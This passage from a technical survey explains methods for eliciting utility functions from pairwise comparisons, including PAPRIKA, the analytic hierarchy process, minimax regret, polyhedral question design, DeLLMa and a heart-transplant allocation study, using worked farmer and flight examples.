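All three functions rank the eight combinations of connections, delay and class in the same order, but flight X is the better choice under the first two and flight Y is the better choice under the third. Even if her values can serve as utilities, three answers that fully determine a ranking may not determine the best choice under uncertainty.

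In 1973, Srinivasan and Shocker used linear programming in this way in a method called LINMAP. It treats each alternative as a point whose coordinates are its attributes. The programme searches for an ideal point and attribute weights that put the preferred alternative in each pair closer to the ideal. This suits attributes whose best level is somewhere in the middle, such as a flight's departure time.

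In the UTA method, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published in 1982, the decision maker ranks a few alternatives that she knows well. The analyst then looks for an additive utility function that reproduces her ranking, using a curve made of straight pieces for each attribute. For example, the analyst might estimate the values of 5-hour and 7-hour flights and set the value of a 6-hour flight halfway between them. If no such function exists, Greco and colleagues list three options: use more pieces, ask her to revise the ranking, or accept a function that comes close.

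When many functions fit, UTA uses only one. Greco and colleagues consider that choice arbitrary, so their method keeps every additive function that fits. One alternative is necessarily at least as good as another if all these functions score it at least as high, and possibly at least as good if any of them does. Suppose the traveller had made only the first two choices. A nonstop flight in business class would necessarily beat a connecting one that is on time and in economy. But some of the functions would rank a flight that is only nonstop above one that is both on time and in business class, and others would not. Showing her such pairs tells her which further comparisons would help.

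Market researchers began using similar methods in the early 1970s under the name conjoint analysis. They describe whole products to consumers, who rate, rank or choose between them. The researchers then estimate a score, called a part-worth, for each level of each attribute. They can keep the number of products small by selecting them carefully. To study the 225 flights, a researcher could describe 25, using each combination of duration and delay once and spreading the classes and connections evenly among them. Many studies now ask only for choices and fit McFadden's model to the answers. If researchers pool many people's answers, each person needs to answer only a few questions, but the average part-worths may not match any one person's preferences.

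### Skipping questions with PAPRIKA

The answers to some comparisons imply the answers to others. In *A new method for scoring additive multi‐attribute value models using pairwise rankings* (2008), Hansen and Ombler introduced a method based on this, called PAPRIKA ("Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives").

The traveller's eight flights make 28 pairs. In 19 of them, one flight is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, so the traveller need not be asked. The other nine pairs contain only six distinct questions, because an attribute cancels out when it is the same for both flights. For example, choosing between a nonstop flight and an on-time one is the same question whether both are in economy or both are in business class.

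If the traveller says that a > b and b > c, the software can infer by transitivity that a > c. It can also infer that a + b > c and a + c > b. It then only needs to ask how b + c compares with a, so three answers rank all eight flights. The order of the questions matters, because comparing a with c first would have required four answers for the same ranking.

The reduction in the number of questions is much larger in bigger problems. Eight attributes with four levels each make 65,536 alternatives and more than two billion pairs. PAPRIKA starts with the easiest questions, those in which only two attributes differ, and needs about 95 of them for a problem of this size. Hansen and Ombler found in simulations that stopping there gives a ranking very close to the one that all the questions would produce.

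PAPRIKA then uses linear programming to find a set of points that fits the answers. Several sets may fit, so the points have the same limitation as the three functions in the flight example. A wrong answer can also lead to further errors, because the software uses it to decide which questions to skip. The statistical models that Thurstone and his successors developed can average out wrong answers, but they need the extra questions that PAPRIKA avoids.

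### The analytic hierarchy process

An analyst can get more information from each comparison by asking how many times better one item is than another. The mathematician Thomas Saaty built the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) on this question in the 1970s. Respondents compare the criteria in pairs, usually on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely different), and then compare the alternatives in the same way under each criterion. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making, Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Wallenius, Dyer and colleagues, 2008) found enormous growth in publications about the method.

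If aᵢⱼ is the number of times better the respondent considers item i than item j, the priorities w of the items satisfy:

λ × wᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ × wⱼ, summed over every item j

In matrix terms, w is the principal eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. When the answers are perfectly consistent, the ratio of any two priorities equals the ratio stated for that pair. Otherwise the priorities are a compromise between the inconsistent answers.

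In *Comparison of Three Multicriteria Decision Making Theories*, Vargas describes researchers deciding what to do with software they had written. They judged research three times as important as market share, and market share five times as important as profit. To be consistent, they would have had to judge research 15 times as important as profit, but they judged it only three times as important. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) measures such inconsistency with a ratio that, by Saaty's rule of thumb, should stay below about 0.10. The researchers' ratio was 0.099. The resulting priorities were 0.479 for research, 0.238 for market share, 0.199 for market development and 0.084 for profit.

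The AHP scores each option by multiplying its priority under each criterion by that criterion's priority and adding up the results. Seeking independent funding for further research scored highest, at 0.389, while a joint venture scored 0.335. Vargas converted the same priorities into an additive utility function, and the same option came first.

The conversion doesn't show that the priorities were utilities, because "three times better" has no clear meaning on an interval scale. Asking how many times more important one criterion is than another also has the same problem as importance weights, because the question leaves out the criteria's ranges.

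The best-known objection concerns rank reversal. In 1983 Belton and Gear published an example with three equally important criteria, where adding a copy of one option changes the order of the others. The first three columns of numbers show the relative merits of the options.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score without the copy | Score with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
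| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.29 |

B wins at first, but A wins once the copy is available, because the priorities under each criterion have to add up to one. Under criterion 1, the copy is as strong as B, so B's share falls from 9/11 to 9/20. Under criterion 2, where the copy is weak, A's share falls only from 9/11 to 9/12.

Defenders of the AHP reply that people's preferences can depend on what else is available. For instance, a woman may like one hat best until she sees a second one just like it, and then buy a different hat because she wants something unusual. Vargas accepts rank reversal as a consequence of treating all judgments as relative. Saaty also offered a version that divides each option's priority under a criterion by the best option's priority under that criterion. Adding a copy of an existing option then changes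 nothing, but adding a new option that is the best under some criterion can still reverse the order of the others.

The hat example is a good reason to include rarity as a criterion when the buyer cares about it, but it doesn't justify a formula that penalises duplicates even when the buyer doesn't. For expected utility, the reversal is a serious defect, because the utility of planting millet shouldn't depend on whether the analyst also lists a second, identical field of rice.

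### Valuing health for a whole country

Health services use additive functions to compare treatments that help patients in different ways. Many describe health with the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 health states. Full health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0. An additive function can value all 3,125 states using only 20 deductions from full health, four for each dimension.

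Researchers can estimate the deductions by asking members of the public which of two health states is better and fitting a model like McFadden's to their answers. But these choices leave the unit of the scores arbitrary. Because none of the choices involves death, the scores could also show that one state is worse than another without showing whether either is worse than being dead.

Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, solved this for England by combining two kinds of question. Interviewers asked 996 adults to make seven pairwise choices each, using a set of 196 pairs out of almost 4.9 million possible ones. Each person also answered time trade-off questions about ten health states from a set of 86, saying how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in the given state. These answers place the state on the scale from 0 to 1.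 The researchers fitted both kinds of answer together, assuming that the scores from the choices are proportional to the time trade-off values.

The worst state had a value of −0.285, and about 5% of states had negative values, meaning they are worse than being dead according to the model. About a third of states were negative under the older British values for a three-level version of the questionnaire. Those older values weren't strictly additive either, because they included an extra deduction whenever any dimension was at its worst level. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, declined to recommend the 2018 values after an independent review criticised the quality of the data.

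Pairwise choices can also do the whole job if each option includes a length of life. Suppose living t years in a health state has this score:

V = t × (α − D)

Here α is the value of a year in full health, and D is the sum of the deductions for that state. Zero years has a score of 0, which sets the value of death at 0. Dividing α − D by α puts the state on the usual scale, so if α is 0.4 and D is 0.1, its value is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The formula assumes that ten years in a state are worth exactly twice as much as five. If people care less about distant years, their choices will reflect that as well as their views about health.

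## Which comparison should be asked next, and when can questioning stop?

An analyst can often recommend a good decision after learning only part of the utility function. Suppose the farmer's answers show that millet is worth at least 0.75 to her in a wet year and at least 0.5 in a dry one. Planting millet then has an expected utility of at least 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is above the 0.60 for rice. The analyst can learn this from three answers, by halving the interval for wet-year millet twice and the interval for dry-year millet once. Narrowing both intervals to less than 0.01 would take 14 answers and lead to the same recommendation.

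Overlapping ranges need more care. Braziunas and Boutilier use two flights as an example. Suppose one flight is worth between 0.6 and 0.9 to a traveller and another is worth between 0.5 and 0.8. The ranges alone don't show which is better. But if both flights are in business class, and the analyst is unsure only of how much she values business class, the first flight is better by 0.1 however much she values it. Asking her about business class would narrow both ranges without helping her to choose.

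The farmer came to the analyst because she can't say whether she would rather plant millet or rice, so the analyst needs to ask easier questions that bear on that choice. To find these questions and tell which ones matter, the analyst needs a description of what is still unknown about her preferences. This can be a probability distribution over utility functions or the set of functions that fit her answers so far.

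### The value of a question

*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) starts with a probability distribution over the utility functions a person might have, which the analyst could estimate from earlier respondents. For each possible question, the analyst calculates the expected value of information, which is how much better the final decision would be, on average, with the answer than without it. The analyst asks the question with the highest value and stops when the expected loss from deciding now is small enough.

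Suppose the analyst thinks the farmer's utilities for millet are equally likely to be 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.8 and 0.7. Millet's expected utility is 0.56 in the first case and 0.76 in the second, for an average of 0.66, so without further questions the analyst would recommend millet. The analyst could ask whether she prefers wet-year millet for certain or a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best harvest and a 0.3 chance of the worst. Her answer would show which case is true. The analyst would then recommend rice in the first case and millet in the second, for an average of (0.60 + 0.76)/2 = 0.68. The question is therefore worth 0.68 − 0.66 = 0.02. The same question with a 0.5 chance of the best harvest is worth nothing, because she would choose the millet in both cases.

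Looking only one question ahead can end the interview too soon. Suppose wet-year millet is worth either 0.55 or 0.70 and dry-year millet either 0.30 or 0.50, with all four combinations equally likely. Millet beats rice only if both utilities are high, by 0.62 to 0.60. If the analyst learns only that the wet-year utility is high, millet averages 0.58, and if only that the dry-year utility is high, 0.575. Neither answer alone would change the recommendation, so each question has a value of zero by itself, although the two together are worth 0.005. Boutilier's formulation avoids this mistake by planning the whole interview as a sequential decision problem, but it requires much more computation.

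These averages also combine the utilities of two possible types of farmer, which assumes that going from the worst harvest to the best matters equally to both.

### Minimax regret

An analyst without a reliable distribution can keep the set of all utility functions that fit the answers. The regret of an action is how much expected utility it gives up compared with the best action. Since this depends on the true utility function, the analyst finds the largest regret that any function in the set allows:

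MR(a) = max [EU(a′, u) − EU(a, u)], over every action a′ and every utility function u in the set

The minimax regret rule is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret. The next table applies it to the farmer, starting from her ranking of the four state–action pairs and adding one answer per row.

| Latest answer | Millet's expected utility | Maximum regret of millet | Maximum regret of rice | Recommendation |
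|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Rice |
| Wet-year millet is above 0.5 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Millet |
| Wet-year millet is above 0.75 | 0.45 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | Millet |
| Dry-year millet is above 0.5 | 0.65 to 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Millet |

The analyst can also use the maximum regret to decide when to stop. If the farmer accepts a possible loss of 0.15, the analyst can stop after two answers. A third answer reduces the maximum regret to zero.

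The order of the questions matters. If the analyst had asked about dry-year millet first, an answer above 0.5 would have shown that wet-year millet is above 0.5 too, because it ranks higher. Millet's maximum regret would have fallen to 0.10 after one answer and to zero after the question about 0.75. In 2006, Boutilier and co-authors developed strategies for choosing questions that reduce this regret as quickly as possible.

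A more cautious approach is to choose the action whose worst case is best. Under this rule, the farmer would still plant rice after the second answer in the table, because millet could be worth as little as 0.45. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* that such decisions can be too conservative when the set of possible utility functions is large. Minimax regret also accounts for what the farmer would lose by planting rice, but it gives an unlikely utility function as much weight as a likely one. Rice's regret of 0.40 comes from the case where the farmer finds both millet harvests as good as the best rice harvest, and hardly anyone would have those preferences.

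### Polyhedral methods

When the utility function is a weighted sum of attributes, each answer restricts the possible weights. If there are three attributes with nonnegative weights that add up to one, the possible weights form a triangle. A choice between two products divides the triangle with a straight line, and the analyst keeps the side where the chosen product has the higher utility. With more attributes, the triangle becomes a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and the line becomes a plane.

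In 2003 and 2004 Olivier Toubia and co-authors published a way to choose these cuts for market research. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, describe the steps for each question:

1. Find the analytic centre of the polyhedron, which is the point where the product of the distances to all the faces is largest.
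2. Fit an ellipsoid around the polyhedron and find its longest axis. This is roughly the direction in which the analyst knows least about the weights.
3. Take the weights at the two points where this axis meets the surface. For each, find the product that a person with those weights would like best, subject to a limit on the product's utility at the centre.
4. Ask the respondent to choose between the two products, and discard the weights that her choice rules out.

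Someone whose weights were at the centre would find the two products about equally good. The cut therefore passes close to the centre and removes about half of the polyhedron, whichever product the respondent chooses.

A wrong answer removes the half of the polyhedron that contains the true weights, and no later answer can restore it. Suppose a weight is really 0.9 and the respondent mistakenly answers as if it were below 0.5. Even if all her later answers indicate a higher weight, the estimate can never rise above 0.5. If the true weight were 0.52, the same mistake would leave an error of only 0.02. People make most of their mistakes when two options are nearly equal, which limits the damage, but a careless answer to an easy early question can do much more harm. Mistakes also become more common as the polyhedron shrinks, because the options being compared become more alike.

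Wei and colleagues also describe two remedies that researchers have tried. When choosing the next question, Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) allow for a limited number of past answers being wrong. Bayesian versions replace the polyhedron with a probability distribution, so an answer makes some weights less likely without excluding them, and later answers can correct an earlier mistake.

### Perpendicular cuts

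Nobody has proved that Toubia's method always finds the true weights, even when every answer is correct. Wei and colleagues attribute this to two problems. Successive cuts can be almost parallel, which leaves the polyhedron long in some other direction, and the ellipsoid puts no firm limit on how far the true weights can be from the centre.

Their coordinate-wise polyhedral method decides on the cuts first and then designs products to match them. It finds the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron and makes a round of cuts through the ball's centre, all at right angles to one another. With N attributes there are N − 1 cuts in a round, because the last weight follows from the others. Each round multiplies the radius of the ball by at most:

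√(1 − 1/(N − 1))

In their example, a simulated respondent has weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first centre is at 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the opening question, the first product scores 0.7 on the second attribute and 0.08 on the third, while the other scores 0.7 on the first attribute only. The respondent chooses the first product because its utility is 0.374 and the other's is 0.14. The next question cuts the triangle at right angles to the first cut. After these two answers, the centre is at about 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, so the largest error in any weight has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2.

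The method's guarantee weakens as the number of attributes grows. With six attributes, the guaranteed reduction in the radius after a round of five questions is only about 11%. If the six weights are non-negative and add up to one, the formula guarantees an error below 0.05 after 165 questions. This is a worst-case bound. In numerical experiments, the method converged about as fast as the original polyhedral method.

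Wei and colleagues assume that respondents never make mistakes. They also extend the method to the utility of money by dividing the utility curve into straight pieces and treating the rise over each piece as a weight. With six pieces, however, the questions they construct to match any desired cut use gambles with seven outcomes each. Since even experienced respondents struggled to compare simpler pairs of gambles, these questions may be too hard for most people.

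### The maximum utility split

Chen and colleagues use a simpler type of question to elicit the utility of money. The respondent chooses between a sure amount and a gamble that pays either the largest possible amount or nothing. An older method picks the sure amount at random and sets the probability of winning the gamble halfway between the lowest and highest utilities that this amount could have. The maximum utility split method sets the probability in the same way but chooses the amount where the gap between those two utilities is widest.

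Suppose the amounts run from nothing to $1,000, the respondent is risk-averse, and her utility rises by at most 0.01 per dollar. Risk aversion means that $100 has a utility of at least 0.1, and the limit on the slope allows it to be as high as 1. The range of possible utilities is widest at $100, and its midpoint is 0.55, so the analyst asks whether she prefers $100 for certain or a 55% chance of $1,000.

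The respondent in Chen and colleagues' example has a utility of about 0.61 for $100, so she takes a sure $100 over a 55% chance of $1,000. Her answer raises the lower limit on her utility for $100 from 0.1 to 0.55 and halves the area between the lowest and highest possible curves. Chen and colleagues compare this with asking about a randomly chosen amount, $700. She would take a sure $700 over an 85% chance of $1,000, and the area would shrink by only a sixth.

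Chen and colleagues prove that the possible curves eventually narrow to the true one, but the guaranteed rate is slow. In this example, their formula guarantees that every utility is within 0.05 only after about 10,400 questions. They report that their method was much faster than this in numerical tests, and faster than the random and polyhedral methods. The proof requires error-free answers. Every question also includes a sure amount, so real respondents would be subject to the certainty effect, and asking more questions of this kind wouldn't correct for it.

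### How many questions are unavoidable?

Some number of questions is necessary however well the analyst chooses them. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, show that learning a linear utility function with d weights to within an error of ε takes a number of questions of at least the order of:

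d × log(1/ε)

There must be enough questions for the answers to distinguish all the possibilities that matter. With six weights and an error of 0.05, there are roughly 20⁵ = 3.2 million possibilities, since the sixth weight follows from the other five. If the respondent can prefer either option or call them equal, 13 questions allow only 3¹³ different sets of answers, or about 1.6 million. By this rough count, which ignores constant factors, at least 14 questions are needed. Each further halving of the error adds about three more.

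This modest growth depends on the utility function being linear. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that when the analyst knows only that more of each attribute is never worse, the information needed to find the outcome with the highest total utility for two people can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

For linear utilities, a 2024 method by Ge and colleagues uses a form of binary search on the attributes and nearly matches the lower limit. Zilberstein and colleagues start with cuts like those of the polyhedral methods, which work quickly at first but can stall when the analyst wants high precision. After at most 30 questions, they switch to a fine grid of millions of candidate weights. The respondent's answers rank a small random sample of these candidates, and the computer discards the other candidates that the ranking rules out. The expected number of questions is guaranteed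 to be at most of order d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)), plus the initial 30.

In simulations with six weights, the combined method needed fewer questions than a method based on minimax regret and about as many as Ge's method. With randomly chosen questions, the estimates had still not reached the required precision after 250 questions. When the simulated answers contained errors, the combined method's estimates had 30% less error than those from Ge's method.

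Zilberstein and colleagues also tested their method on 26 people, and no comparable data has been shown for the other three 2026 methods covered here. Participants compared pairs of results that a heart-transplant system might achieve, such as more years of life gained but fewer transplants for disadvantaged patients. They answered 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Each then answered ten random questions as a check, and the fitted weights agreed with 75.8% of these answers. Agreement rose to 80.0% when answers that two results were too close to call were excluded.

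People repeat the same choice between gambles only about 75–85% of the time, so there may be little room to improve on these figures. Zilberstein and colleagues also gave language models the answers and written explanations from the 13 participants who provided both. The best model predicted 79.2% of the check answers, compared with 82.3% for the weights. But the people who finished may not be typical, because the study excluded those who gave up, which they did after about eight questions on average.

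Forty questions may be more than a single decision needs, because the method continues until it has estimated the weights precisely, even if the best option is clear much earlier. Zilberstein and colleagues aim for this precision because the options available to a transplant system change over time, and precise weights can be reused. For a farmer deciding only what to plant this year, a rule based on regret or the value of information would usually stop sooner.

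### Looking only for the best option

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) applies the same idea to the analytic hierarchy process, in which respondents say how many times better one alternative is than another. Fifteen alternatives form 105 pairs, but many of these pairs compare two alternatives that have no chance of being the best.

The ALEC method begins with 15 comparisons that link all the alternatives, directly or through others. After each answer, it re-ranks the alternatives, and the respondent compares the top-ranked one with the highest-ranked alternative she has not yet compared it with. Once she has compared the top-ranked alternative with all the others, ALEC moves on to the second-ranked one.

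A formula from electrical circuits explains why direct comparisons are useful. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek treat each comparison as a resistor of 1 ohm and assume that errors in the answers are independent and equally large. The uncertainty about the gap between two alternatives is then proportional to the resistance between them. If only a chain of three comparisons connects them, the resistance is 3. Adding a direct comparison reduces it to:

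3/(1 + 3) = 0.75

No other single new comparison would reduce it as much. The formula doesn't determine which gap to investigate, so concentrating on the leader is a rule of thumb.

The method estimates the probability that the leader falls more than 5% short of the best alternative. It stops when an upper limit on this probability drops to 10% or, with 15 alternatives, after 30 additional comparisons. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated interviews at each noise level. The second and third columns show how often the method found the best alternative without stopping early.

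| Typical error in an answer | Best found after 45 comparisons | Best found after all 105 | Average comparisons with the stopping rule | Loss above 5% when the 10% limit ended the questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.16 | 85.9% | 85.5% | 35.2 | 0.1% |
| Factor of 1.35 | 75.2% | 76.1% | 38.7 | 3.5% |
| Factor of 1.65 | 65.2% | 67.5% | 41.6 | 9.5% |

Asking less than half of the comparisons identified the best alternative almost as often as asking all of them. The stopping rule saved less, avoiding 11–36% of the additional comparisons in problems with 11 and 15 alternatives. With 15 alternatives and the noisiest answers, 72% of interviews reached the maximum number of comparisons.

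The 10% limit also depends on what the analyst assumes about the respondent's consistency. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek assumed smaller errors, the method stopped earlier, but with the noisiest answers about 17% of the interviews it stopped had losses above 5%. These losses are in the priorities of the analytic hierarchy process, so a 5% loss is not necessarily 5% of expected utility. Unlike the maximum utility split and the coordinate-wise method, ALEC allows for errors in the answers, but Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested it only in simulations. They say the main next step is an experiment with people.

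### Pairs or rankings

An analyst can also collect many comparisons at once by asking for a ranking. A ranking of nine items shows the preference within all 36 pairs, whereas asking about one pair at a time would take at least 19 questions in the worst case to establish the same order.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used this shortcut to train language models. People ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs to train a model to predict human preferences. At first they shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate observation, but the model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training data. Keeping the pairs from each ranking together during training solved the problem. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, but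 they overlap in what they reveal, so they provide less information than 36 independent answers.

People also seem to rank the top of a list more reliably than the bottom. A ranking can be read as a series of choices, in which the respondent picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. *Specifying and Testing Econometric Models for Rank-Ordered Data* (Hausman and Ruud, 1987) allowed the later choices to be more random than the earlier ones. *Analysis of the Reliability of Preference Ranking Data* (Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi, 1992) found that choices at different ranks were not equally reliable. If the analyst treats all the pairs implied by a ranking alike, careless decisions near the bottom can distort the scores.

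A single ranking also hides inconsistency because it can't contain a cycle. An analyst would therefore need several overlapping rankings to fit Bradley–Terry scores. Separate questions also let the analyst choose each one based on the last answer.

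## How does an elicited utility function pick an action?

After the utilities have been elicited, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose the farmer's utilities for millet are 0.8 in a wet year and 0.7 in a dry one, and the probability of a wet year is 0.6. Millet then has an expected utility of 0.76 and rice has 0.60, so she should plant millet. But the utilities and the probability are estimates, so she needs to know whether plausible errors in them would change the recommendation.

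### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis works out how far an estimate has to move before a different action becomes best. If p is the probability of a wet year, rice has an expected utility of p and millet has 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p), which equals 0.7 + 0.1p. Rice is better when:

p > 0.7 + 0.1p, which means p > 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78

Millet is the wrong choice only if the farmer's estimate of 0.6 is more than about 18 percentage points too low. For the farmer with utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. At 0.6 she should plant rice, but a slightly drier forecast would make millet the better choice.

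We can use the same numbers to value a perfect forecast. If the first farmer knew the weather in advance, she would plant rice in wet years and millet in dry ones, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, which is 0.12 more than she gets from always planting millet. The second farmer would gain 0.20 from a perfect forecast, so she has more reason to pay for one.

The analyst can test the utilities in the same way. With p at 0.6 and the utility of wet-year millet at 0.8, the utility of dry-year millet could fall from 0.7 to 0.3 before rice matched millet's expected utility. An error in the utility of wet-year millet alone can't change the choice. She ranks wet-year millet above dry-year millet, so its utility must be above 0.7, and millet would have the higher expected utility even if both were 0.7.

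However, changing one number at a time can give false reassurance. If both utilities are 0.2 too high, the true values are 0.6 and 0.5 and she should plant rice, although neither error alone would change her choice. Such errors are plausible because the certainty effect and probability weighting tend to push all the answers to standard gambles in the same direction.

### How DeLLMa makes a decision

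Liu and colleagues designed DeLLMa to carry out the whole process for a user who describes a goal, a list of actions and some background information in ordinary language. It works as follows:

1. A language model names the factors, and their plausible values, that make up the states.
2. The model rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program turns these ratings into probabilities and draws a sample of states.
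3. The program pairs each sampled state with every action, shuffles the pairs and divides them into overlapping batches. The model ranks each batch according to the user's goal.
4. The program converts the rankings into pairwise comparisons, counting either every pair in a batch or only the wins of the top item. A batch of 32 gives 496 comparisons the first way and 31 the second.
5. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to the comparisons and treats them as the utilities U(θ, a).
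6. It averages each action's scores over the sampled states and recommends the action with the highest average.

The average in the last step needs no weights, because likely states appear more often in the sample. Using the same states for every action makes the comparison fairer, since otherwise one crop could look better just because its sample included more wet years. The batches overlap, which links their items so that one set of scores can cover all of them. Four actions and 64 states give 256 state–action pairs, which took about ten calls to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

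DeLLMa treats the factors as independent to keep the calculation simple. This could matter to a farmer if droughts raise the price of grain, because the sample would then contain too few years with both drought and high grain prices, when a surviving millet crop is most valuable.

### What the DeLLMa tests measured

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on two sets of 120 problems. In the first, a farmer chooses which fruit to plant, based on a September 2021 report from the US Department of Agriculture and that year's prices and yields in California. The correct answer is the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. In the second, an investor sees two years of monthly share prices and chooses one share to hold during December 2023. The correct answer is the share with the highest return.

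At its best, DeLLMa with GPT-4 chose correctly in 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the share problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly. In one direct answer, GPT-4 recommended grapefruit because its price was high, although bad weather the year before had driven the price up. Ranking outcomes under several possible weather conditions helps a model avoid this mistake.

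The 120 problems in the fruit set are less varied than their number suggests, because they are all the combinations of two or more of the same seven fruits, judged on the same year. The fruit that did best that year is the correct answer in 63 of them, and the runner-up is correct in another 31. Knowing only which two fruits did best, and in what order, would be enough to score at least 78%, which is more than DeLLMa scored. Random guessing would score about 30%, so o1-preview did little better than chance.

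The tests also score decisions in hindsight. If our farmer plants millet and the year turns out wet, rice would have done better, so the tests would count her choice as wrong. This would happen in 60% of years, even though millet is the right choice given what she knows.

A more basic limitation is that the correct answers don't depend on anyone's preferences. Revenue and returns are already numbers, so a good forecast would be enough to find the best action. Under these tests, a cautious choice is an error if it earns a lower return. The results show that working through possible states helped GPT-4 predict which option would earn the most, but not that the scores represented a user's trade-offs.

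DeLLMa's forecasts contributed little to its score when the model was GPT-4. In a smaller version of the fruit test, it scored 60.0% with the forecasts and 58.3%, two problems fewer, when every value of a factor had the same probability. With Anthropic's Claude 3, the same change lowered the score from 40.8% to 32.5%.

Liu and colleagues checked the rankings more directly by comparing them with human judgments between two state–action pairs. The models agreed with the human annotators 65–70% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 77.5% of the time. But the annotators were the authors, and they judged which outcome better served the goal in the prompt. The agreement therefore shows that the models' rankings fit that goal fairly well, but not whether they reflect how a particular farmer would weigh income against the risk of a failed crop.

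These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024. *DecisionFlow* (2025) tested another decision method on the same two sets of problems, with GPT-4o among the models. Its GPT-4 figures for DeLLMa, 70.0% and 61.7% for the version that counts every pair, come from the published results. It still measures the share of correct answers, so it has the same limitations.

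### Language models as stand-ins for a user

Testing whether a model can stand in for a user requires real users whose preferences differ. Zilberstein and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with three more recent language models. They gave the models the answers and written explanations of 13 people from their heart-transplant study, then had the models predict each person's answers to ten further questions. In a second version, they also gave the models the weights they had fitted to that person's answers.

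| | Answers and explanations | Fitted weights as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% |

The fitted weights alone correctly predicted 82.3% of the 130 answers. The best model correctly predicted four fewer answers than that when it had the weights, and 12 fewer when it didn't. The models' extra information about people's reasons therefore did not make up for the lack of an explicit utility function. The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit from combining that information with the weights.

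Without information about the user, a model may fall back on its own preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Goli and Singh that found language models less patient than people when choosing between earlier and later rewards. A model with that tendency, choosing on a user's behalf, would undervalue an orchard that takes five years to bear fruit.

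A model can choose very consistently and still disagree with the person it advises. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. These were the models' own choices, so this accuracy doesn't show that the models agree with the people they advise.

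A user can't infer a model's trade-offs from its recommendations alone. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) studies medical decisions in which a model can diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. Leaving deferral aside, suppose a model diagnoses the illness. If it thinks the patient has a 20% chance of being ill, its choice makes sense only if missing an illness is at least four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the two errors could be equally bad. The paper's method therefore elicits the model's probabilities before inferring how it weighs the errors.

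### Allocating donor hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues' main study covers every step from people's answers to a policy. The United States is reviewing how it allocates donor hearts, and one proposal is to adopt the system it already uses for lungs. That system ranks patients by a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency and distance from the donor. To help set the weights, the transplant network used the analytic hierarchy process, asking people which of two attributes was more important. Such questions have the usual problem with importance weights.

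Zilberstein and colleagues have a different objection. They think people should say what they want the whole system to achieve, and a computer should then work out which patients to prioritise. Their 26 respondents came from academic communities and answered about 40 questions each. In one example, the second option offered 10.4 years of life gained per donor, compared with 9.7 under the first, and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities.

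The researchers averaged everyone's weights and used them to calculate the best possible allocation of hearts for January to March 2019, with full knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive. They trained a neural network to imitate that allocation without knowing future arrivals, then simulated the resulting policy on records from April to December. The table compares this policy with the current one and with a rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life.

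| | Average weight | Current policy | Most years gained | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
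| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

With perfect foresight, the utility would have been 0.466. The trained policy achieved 95% of that, compared with 66% for the current policy.

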